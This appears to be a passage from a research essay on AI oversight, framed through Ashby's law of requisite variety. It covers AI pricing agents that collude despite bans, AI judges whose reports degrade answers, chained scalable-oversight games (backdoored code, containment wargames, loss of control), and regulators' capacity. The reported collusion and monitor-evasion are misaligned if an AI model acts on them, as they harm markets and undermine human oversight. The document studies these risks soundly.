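In 90 experimental runs, a written ban mostly failed to stop AI agents from colluding, which is enough to refute the claim that such a ban always works. A small experiment is much weaker evidence of how well rules would work in other markets. Enforced rules reduced severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent, but the market had only two firms and two products, so those percentages can't be applied to a country's food shops.

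Collusion could be harder in real markets than in these models, because many real markets have more sellers, changing costs and new firms that enter when prices are high. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that real firms also meet the same competitors year after year and face predictable seasons, which help sellers coordinate. Both arguments are plausible, and which effect is stronger probably varies by industry.

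The effect of mixing different agents on collusion is also unsettled. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms use different models, instructions and information. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites evidence that agents collude less when they differ. But in the Cournot experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

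These experiments leave out the connections between markets, which is their most important omission for claims about a whole economy. None had a bank that lent to both the shops and their suppliers, so none could show how a failure in one market spreads to the next. The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* also did not learn from earlier purchases. Bansal and colleagues recommend adding repeated trade and sudden shocks, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest supervised real-world trials, such as agents that manage a university campus's electricity grid.

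Small simulations may be more useful as tests of particular agents. The position paper on collusion risks proposes that companies prove their agents compete, in situations like those the agents will face, before the agents make market decisions. The results of Bichler and colleagues imply that this proof should cover the whole set-up, including what the agent sees and how often it acts. Ten models, ten sets of instructions and ten kinds of memory make 1,000 different agents, which can meet in 500,500 different pairs, counting pairs of the same agent. Testers could try only a sample, and they would have to start again when the next model appeared.

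Enforcement would also create work for people. The regulator in the Cournot experiment issued about 8.1 warnings or fines per run. At that rate, it would issue about 81,000 across 10,000 real markets, which a program could handle easily. But if firms appealed one in a hundred, people would have to decide in about 810 cases whether the firms had colluded or only appeared to.

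## AI models that judge the work of AI models

The regulator in the Cournot experiment could be a simple program because it only had to compare quantities, prices and market shares. To decide whether a contract or a plan is acceptable, a regulator has to read it. AI systems write far more than people can read, so companies often use a second language model, called a *judge*, to check their work. A judge works faster than human reviewers, but if it flags good and bad work alike, it has very little of what *Reframing AI Loss of Control* calls effective variety.

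*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) treated AI judges as regulators and varied the information they received. In one example, a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only this fluent, cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. The same judge found the error when it also saw the passages.

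### Regulation by outcome alone

Kumar and colleagues compare a judge that sees only the output to a thermostat, which Ashby called an *error-controlled* regulator because it works from errors alone. Ashby concluded that the success of such a regulator "can at best be partial". To see why, suppose that two different disturbances led to the same outcome. A regulator that sees only the outcome would have responded to both in the same way. But in Ashby's basic tables, the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes, which contradicts the assumption. Each disturbance therefore produces a different outcome, and the regulator has removed no variety.

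A thermostat works because a room cools gradually, which lets the thermostat correct a small error before it becomes a large one. This kind of regulation requires intermediate states between acceptable and disastrous, and enough time to act. A land animal passes through many degrees of thirst before it dies, but there may be no such warning before a payment goes to the wrong account.

The comparison between a thermostat and an AI judge is inexact because a thermostat has a target temperature, while a judge that reads an answer without the instructions behind it has no statement of what the answer was supposed to achieve.

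### A judge whose reports change the answer

For their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues used instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as the length of the answer or the words it must contain. The loop had four steps:

1. A language model answered an instruction.
2. A judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported what was wrong with the answer.
3. The first model revised its answer in response to the report.
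4. A program checked which requirements, or constraints, the answer met before and after the revision.

The last step does not use an AI judge, because a second judge might share the first one's mistakes and count them as improvements. The effect of the loop is

(constraints fixed − constraints broken) / all constraints.

The table shows one round of revision for 1,080 answers with 1,664 constraints. An effect of +0.05 means the share of constraints met rose by five percentage points.

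| What the model received | Constraints broken | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from a judge that saw only the answer | 331 | −0.145 |
| An instruction to revise, without a report | 56 | +0.025 |
| Reports from a judge that also saw the instruction | 64 | +0.038 |
| The checking program's own list of failures | 13 | +0.059 |

The uninformed judge's reports were worse than no report. With them, the model fixed 90 constraints, nearly as many as the 98 it fixed unaided, but broke 331, six times as many as it broke unaided. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the broken constraints, and the model damaged the other 146 while changing something else. Further rounds lowered the share of constraints met, which fell from 85.1 to 68.3 per cent over three rounds in a subset of 300 answers.

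On the same subset, Kumar and colleagues varied how many of an instruction's constraints they gave the judge. The effect was −0.120 with none, +0.042 with a random 63 per cent, and +0.048 with all of them. Giving the judge 63 per cent of the constraints therefore produced most of the benefit of giving it the full list.

They present this as a test of requisite variety, but it is a weak one. They ran the comparison only once, and the partial list had a different format from the full one. Telling the model to revise without giving it any report improved these answers by 0.059, so even the fully informed judge added nothing to what the model could do by rereading its instructions. The experiment also varied how much the judge knew about the goal, not how many responses it could make, and a regulator that doesn't know its goal will fail however many responses it has.

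A second experiment, with factual questions, comes closer to Ashby's point about disturbances. The uninformed judge saw the question and the answer but not the source text. The source made a large difference to the loop only when the judge used it well. With Gemini as the judge, the effect was −0.037 without the source and +0.013 with it, and the second figure is too small to distinguish from zero. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect was −0.073 without the source and +0.157 with it.

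Simply telling the model to revise did the most damage in arithmetic, where it turned 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to see whether it has followed it, but has nothing to check a finished calculation against. A company should therefore compare its judge's results with those from simply asking for a revision and from leaving the answer alone.

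### Accurate reports and informative ones

The format of a judge's report limits how much information it can convey. A score from one to five carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and only if all five scores are equally common. In the experiment, 192 of 298 answers received a five, so each score carried an average of 1.56 bits. An answer that must meet three constraints can meet or fail them in eight combinations, which take three bits to specify, so a single score from one to five cannot distinguish all eight.

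Kumar and colleagues compared such scores with more detailed reports on the 300 answers. A false complaint here is a complaint in the report about a constraint the answer had met.

| Form of the report | Effect | Met constraints that drew a false complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Score from one to five | +0.036 | Does not apply, since a score names no constraint |
| Judge's list of failed constraints | +0.013 | 60.5 per cent |
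| Judge's comments in free text | +0.059 | 51.9 per cent |
| Checking program's list of failures | +0.074 | 1.2 per cent |

Unlike a score, the judge's list could specify exactly what the model should fix, but it did worse than the score because so many of its complaints were false. Among the detailed reports, the more accurate ones helped more. The checking program's reports helped most, although it produced fewer distinct reports than the judge did in either detailed form. Capacity is therefore necessary but not sufficient, which agrees with the entropy form of Ashby's law.

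The evidence for the ranking by accuracy is suggestive at best. Kumar and colleagues noticed it after their prediction for this experiment had failed. The ranking then held for two more sets of questions, but with only three regulators in each set, a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in six. Of the 81 predictions they tested in the study, 32 met the standard set in advance, and most of the numerical predictions they derived from theory failed.

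Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) start from a similar idea in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. Their weak critic only has to suggest a direction for revision that does not mislead the stronger model. It doesn't have to solve the task or pick the right answer.

### What a more capable judge can add

Giving an AI judge the documents it needs to check a claim can improve its accuracy more than replacing it with a more expensive judge. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims about documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Each judge's score was the average of the share of unsupported claims it rejected and the share of supported claims it accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

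A very knowledgeable judge could still recognise some false claims from memory, and a sample of three judges is too small to show how many. But however intelligent a judge is, it cannot recover a distinction that is missing from both its input and its existing knowledge. Ashby's railway signalman has the same difficulty in fog. He knows his job and can work every signal, but he cannot tell where the trains are.

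However, attenuating the source kept most of the differences the judge needed to find errors. In another test, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11 per cent of the text. It found 90.8 per cent of the marked errors, compared with 92.7 per cent with the full source, but raised slightly more false alarms.

The judge also does not always have to be as versatile as the writer. In answers based on documents, a small model that only tests whether one statement follows from another found about as many errors as the language model did, with a quarter fewer false alarms. But it failed when the writer had paraphrased the source, and rejected 92 per cent of correct summaries in one test.

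### Chains of overseers

People may eventually need to oversee AI systems that are more capable than any judge they already trust. One proposal is a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. This is two-stage regulation repeated many times, except that each overseer has to assess a model more capable than itself, whereas the maker of a thermostat can check it with a thermometer.

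The whole chain works only if every link does. If the links succeed independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chain succeeds with probability

p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ.

If each link in a chain of ten succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. For the chain to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each link must succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

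Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how reliable such links might be. They had language models play four games in which an overseer faces an opponent that is trying to get past it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the chance that the overseer wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

and d is the opponent's lead in points. The overseer wins half the time if d is zero, 24 per cent of the time if it is 200, and 9 per cent if it is 400.

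Skill at overseeing does not rise at the same rate as general ability, so Engels and colleagues also fitted a line relating the two for each game. They used these lines to calculate how often a chain with the best number of links would succeed if the final model were 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7 per cent |
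| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5 per cent |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | Contain a fictional AI in a role-play | 9.4 per cent |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in debate, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's large apparent advantage in safety may be misleading. The estimates fall further as the gap in ability grows.

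These percentages were calculated without running any chains. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so a gap of 400 is larger than any tested. The opponents were also following instructions to play a role, and the models are now old. The study is better evidence that oversight can fail often than of how often it fails in any current system.

### When more links help

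Intermediate overseers make each step easier but add steps that can fail. Suppose that the final model is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and that each of those points is worth one point in the game. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both players are equally able. The formula then gives these results:

| Links | Opponent's lead at each link | Success of each link | Success of the chain |
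|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 2 | 0 | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 4 | −200 | 76 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 8 | −300 | 85 per cent | 27 per cent |

A chain of four links succeeds more often than a chain of one or eight. If the game did not favour the overseer, one link would succeed 1 per cent of the time and two links only 0.8 per cent. Engels and colleagues proved that a single link is best in that case, since a longer chain only adds places to fail. The first priority is therefore a form of oversight in which checking is easier than getting past the check.

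Repeated use makes even a good chain risky. If a chain has a 1% chance of failing at each use, independent of the other uses, the chance that it has never failed drops below half after 69 uses. At one new model a month, that takes less than six years. Engels and colleagues use this kind of calculation for failures that would permanently end human control. The outlook would be better if people could detect a failure and recover from it.

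Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the links fail independently. If ten links all failed in the same 5 per cent of cases, the chain would succeed 95 per cent of the time instead of 60. But an additional overseer with the same weakness would catch no further errors. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that supervising models can inherit the biases of the models they monitor, and recommends giving supervisors different sources of information and separate authority.

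### Later tests of weak supervision

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) built a real chain, though to teach models rather than contain them. The first was a small model that solved 6.9 per cent of a set of chess puzzles. They trained a larger model on its answers, then trained the next on that model's answers, and so on. The table shows how many puzzles the largest model solved.

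| Training answers | Directly from the smallest model | At the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.1 per cent | 39.1 per cent |
| Unreliable answers filtered out | 44.1 per cent | 48.2 per cent |

The chain helped only slightly until a filter, trained on puzzles with known solutions, removed answers that were probably wrong. About 95 per cent of the answers it kept from the smallest model were correct. In Ashby's terms this is supplementation, because the small teacher, the filter and the larger model's own abilities each supplied part of the selection.

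The intermediate steps raised performance here, even though each added link lowers the product of probabilities, which measures the chance that every link holds. A few wrong answers at one stage make the next model slightly worse at chess, but in a chain meant to control a dangerous model, one failed link could be enough to lose control. Using models that are closer in ability may help in both cases. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the weak and strong models were closer in size, which is a reason to use intermediate models.

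An overseer can also get help from another model without a long chain. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker judges to decide whether stronger models had solved programming and logic problems correctly. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5 per cent of the logic problems and the judge 12.5 per cent. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, and in some trials an independent critic's opinion.

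The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. It helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough. Five pairings support only a promising hypothesis, which a company could test on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

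These methods belong to *scalable oversight*, the attempt to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

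## Public regulators that use AI

Public agencies oversee many of the same AI systems as the companies that build them, but have far less money and fewer specialists. Some political theorists conclude that governments will have to use AI to oversee these systems. Heidelberg (2026), in *Nobody's Decision*, writes that "to regulate or control AI, we will need AI". How much AI would help depends partly on what the agencies lack, since a program that finds violations is of little use to an agency with no power to stop them.

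### Small agencies and large companies

The US government's testing centre for advanced AI, part of the Commerce Department, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts its budget at about $10 million a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends $2.1 billion, 210 times as much, on overseeing drugs. The comparison is a little unfair, because many more companies make drugs than make the most advanced AI models. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would have narrowed the gap by giving the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

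Gardhouse and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, slightly fewer than its target of 140. They work in six units, some of which have little to do with enforcement. Twenty-four companies have signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models, so even if the whole staff worked on them, each company would have about five employees assigned to it. METR, a private organisation that studies almost only the risks of AI agents, has 30 people. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall.

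Pay makes these posts hard to fill. The table shows what Gardhouse and colleagues found for technical specialists.

| Employer | Base pay in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000 to 175,000 |
| METR | 200,000 to 340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000 to 422,000, and over 724,000 for some roles |

At METR's rates, the US centre's entire budget would pay for 29 to 50 specialists and leave nothing for the large amount of computing power that testers need. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the EU AI Office would get such access.

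Companies release few enough new models that a small expert team can still test each one thoroughly. But the team cannot follow all the agents that customers then run on those models, in settings no tester has seen. Agencies mainly respond by leaving the first round of sorting to the companies. Under the EU AI Act, most providers classify their own systems and check their own compliance before selling them. This attenuates the variety that agencies must handle, but the companies doing the sorting gain most from leniency. Even honest companies may struggle to classify their systems, since experts who examined 106 uses of AI could not clearly classify nearly 40 per cent of them.

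California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, takes a similar approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and others, explains that companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, because they have much of the expertise, and that government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Officials will also need a filter of their own to decide which incident reports to read first. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that voluntary disclosure reveals only what companies choose to share, and that audits should be mandatory and independent.

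### One audit a year

The Illinois law SB 315 will require large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Jeroen Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* says that a single audit is "in the wrong class" as the only check on a fleet of AI agents. Janssen calls this an application of Ashby's law and not a proof, and grades the claim as a defensible inference that others could contest.

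More frequent checks can reduce the harm a fault causes before it is found. Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day and a faulty update makes one in 10,000 harmful, or five a day. If the fault is equally likely to start on any day and only the annual audit can reveal it, it lasts six months on average and causes about 900 harmful actions. With a monthly check, it would cause about 75 on average.

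Under SB 315, though, an auditor can review records from the whole year, as an accountant does. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in Illinois, California and New York also cover safety frameworks and incident reporting, so officials should hear of some problems between audits. An annual audit is also better suited to checking a company's procedures than its agents' actions. If an auditor finds in January that a company tests every update before release, the company will probably still be doing so in March.

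Reading a year of records helps only if they contain the answer. Janssen describes an organisation in which one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Both stay within their permissions. The auditor wants to know whether anything the first agent read ended up in the second agent's messages. A log that lists each action, its time and whether the agent had permission would look the same whether or not this happened, and a longer log of the same kind would not help.

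Janssen argues that the record must also contain the legal categories of the data and the channel, and the link between what one agent read and what the other sent. Even then, the record could be false, or it could miss an employee who reads one screen and types into another. He has no results yet, but he plans to test the idea by giving three groups of experts different kinds of record for the same cases and comparing how many questions they answer correctly.

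Auditors may also be scarce. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what the job involves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Trust is also a problem. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may also prefer a lenient one.

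### Agencies that already use AI

For years, tax and safety agencies have used machine learning, mostly to decide where officials should look. The Guardian reported in 2022 that software searching aerial photographs had helped the French tax authority find more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, which brought in about €10 million. The software had made many mistakes at first, such as taking solar panels for pools. Officials can easily correct such mistakes by looking at the photographs.

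Chicago compared the order in which its food inspectors had visited restaurants over two months in 2014 with the order that a statistical model recommended. Inspectors following the model's order would have found critical violations about a week earlier on average, with no additional inspections. The US Treasury announced in October 2024 that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in a year, but that figure does not show how much it would have recovered with its older methods.

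The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of error and fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official reviewed each high-scoring claim but had no information about why the model had picked it. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause of the scandal, since the authority also demanded full repayment for small mistakes.

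A program can also pursue a badly chosen goal effectively. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not ask about race. They found that choosing tax returns to avoid fruitless audits tended to widen the gap, while choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. This seemingly technical choice of target affects which people the agency investigates.

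AI that writes text makes other kinds of errors. CNN reported in 2025 that, according to employees, an AI assistant at the FDA called Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. Employees who have to check every citation may save little time by using it.

The successful programs helped agencies make better use of a limited number of inspections. They are weaker evidence about regulating AI agents, which might learn to evade detection, as the swimming pools found in aerial photographs could not. They also do not show that a regulator always needs AI. A simple rule was enough for CME's Stop Logic to pause a market, because a machine could measure the danger directly. The case for AI is stronger when a regulator has to interpret large numbers of contracts or plans, but the AI's mistakes are also harder to notice there than in an aerial photograph.

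### Three proposals for more capacity

Three proposals would increase what regulators can oversee, and they divide the work in different ways.

| Proposal | Who sets the goals | Who sees the data | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | The government sets the outcomes, and the private regulators choose the methods | The private regulators, which the government checks | The private regulators, and the government by withdrawing their licences |
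| Automated compliance | Lawmakers and agencies, through ordinary rules | The company's own AI systems, and the agency as far as the rules require | The company first, then the agency with its existing powers |
| Evaluators inside companies | The government, through safety standards | Government evaluators, before a model's release | The commerce secretary, who can block a release |

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes requiring AI companies to buy regulation from one of several private firms licensed by the government. These firms would compete to find cheaper or better ways of reaching the required outcomes, and could use AI to do so. Under this two-stage regulation, officials would choose and check the regulators instead of examining every AI system themselves.

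Competition could also reward lenient regulators. The government can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients cause too much harm, but this works only for harms common enough to count. Suppose a strict regulator leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a lenient one leaves 1 per cent. After ten years, the strict one has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90 per cent chance. The government can therefore learn very little from a clean record about which kind of regulator it has licensed.

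California will soon designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). According to Kornbluh, an expert report for Governor Gavin Newsom goes further and recommends that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest AI developers. These auditors could find within days a fault that an annual audit might miss for months.

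Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier propose the second approach in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). They expect that AI systems will be able to do much compliance work cheaply, and suggest that lawmakers could pass some rules now that take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with them. This would reduce the harm of regulating too early and help small companies that cannot afford large legal departments.

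However, AI may become dangerous before it can fill in the forms, in which case the rule would take effect too late. Cheap compliance could also overwhelm the agency. If a report costs a company $40,000, the company will probably send only what the law requires. If it costs $40, an agency that used to receive a hundred reports a year may receive ten thousand, and its officials would then need AI to read the AI-written reports.

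The third proposal, from the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House outlined the act on 19 November 2026 and have since published it as a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that the evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed too dangerous. Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would also impose civil penalties and let states adopt stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

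The draft would also let the testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. In Ashby's terms, this would slow the growth in the variety of disturbances instead of trying to keep up with it. No other proposal here does this, and it would help even a regulator that gained no new staff.

Evaluators inside a company can see a model months before the public does, but they are expensive. Six people at each of five companies would cost $8.1 million a year at the midpoint of METR's pay range, about four-fifths of the centre's current budget. They would also work beside people who earn more and might hire them, which could make them reluctant to block a release. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

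### Powers that software cannot supply

Ramzanali and Lenhart think that governments mainly lack suitable laws. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. When governments improvise like this, stretching old laws to cover new technologies, they build up what Ramzanali and Lenhart call "regulatory debt".

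They make a similar point about a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator. FINRA can do its job because it enforces laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century and because the SEC supervises it. An industry body for AI would have neither unless Congress acted first.

AI may help an agency choose among its legal powers, which are columns in Ashby's table, but it cannot add new ones. Suppose the US testing centre used AI to establish with certainty that a new model was dangerous. If the centre could only ask the company to wait, that knowledge might achieve very little. The EU's authorities, by contrast, can inspect companies without warning, demand source code under certain conditions, have products withdrawn and impose fines, but they may not have enough specialists to know when to do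 so. Software that finds violations would therefore be more useful to them than to the US centre.

Money and variety overlap as explanations, since an agency gets much of its variety by hiring people and buying computers. But more money would not protect an agency's independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Kornbluh adds that the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. Kornbluh proposes writing specific duties and deadlines into the law, with default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses them. These rules work even when the agency is short of staff or its leaders would rather do nothing.

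### Navigating complex systems

Other critics doubt that control is the right aim. Judge and Elahi, in *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, argue that regulators should accept that they can navigate complex systems but not control them, because such systems react in ways that nobody can predict. They consider the illusion of control particularly dangerous. They expect AI and networks of sensors to improve regulators' methods, but think a change of attitude matters more. They want regulators to watch for early signs of trouble, change their rules as they learn, and work with people outside their field.

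Their best example is a lightning strike in Britain in August 2019. The electricity network responded as its engineers intended and disconnected about a million customers for some 45 minutes. But the disturbance also shut down 60 commuter trains, half of which could not restart until a technician arrived. Railway companies cancelled 371 trains, and several large London stations closed for hours on a Friday evening.

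Each regulator can therefore succeed by its own standards while the public suffers from problems that arise between their areas of responsibility. If drivers had been able to restart all the trains themselves, the delays would probably have been much shorter. Engineers can make that possible without predicting every lightning strike, so the example does not show that control is impossible.

The disagreement is partly about words. A regulator in Ashby's sense has to keep a few essential variables within their limits, but it does not have to predict or direct everything a system does. This is compatible with the adaptive methods that Judge and Elahi recommend. Their approach is less suitable where the first serious mistake would be irreversible.

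### People who cannot check their regulator

Heidelberg objects that societies developed AI partly to perfect their systems of control, so each attempt to control AI with more AI makes people more dependent on it. He compares this to a disease caused by medical treatment, and asks who will control the controller.

People can depend on a regulator without losing control of it, as a family depends on its thermostat but can check the temperature with a thermometer. If people cannot tell whether the regulator is following their goals, they may still set goals without deciding what happens. The Dutch officials who reviewed claims without knowing the reasons for the scores were already close to this position. Developers may not be able to help, either. Kornbluh quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A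 regulator built on the same models as the systems it oversees may also share their errors.

Random inspections offer a partial remedy. Elzayn and colleagues could estimate how well the IRS chose its audits because the agency also audits some tax returns at random. An agency that relied on AI could check its system in the same way. Suppose an AI system has cleared 100,000 companies, and human inspectors visit 500 of them at random. If they find serious violations at 20, the system has probably cleared about 4,000 companies that it should have stopped.

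The agency would have to spend staff time on many companies that had done nothing wrong, and keep inspectors who could do the work without AI. Their visits also cannot reveal the AI system's mistakes if the inspectors need the same system to recognize a violation.
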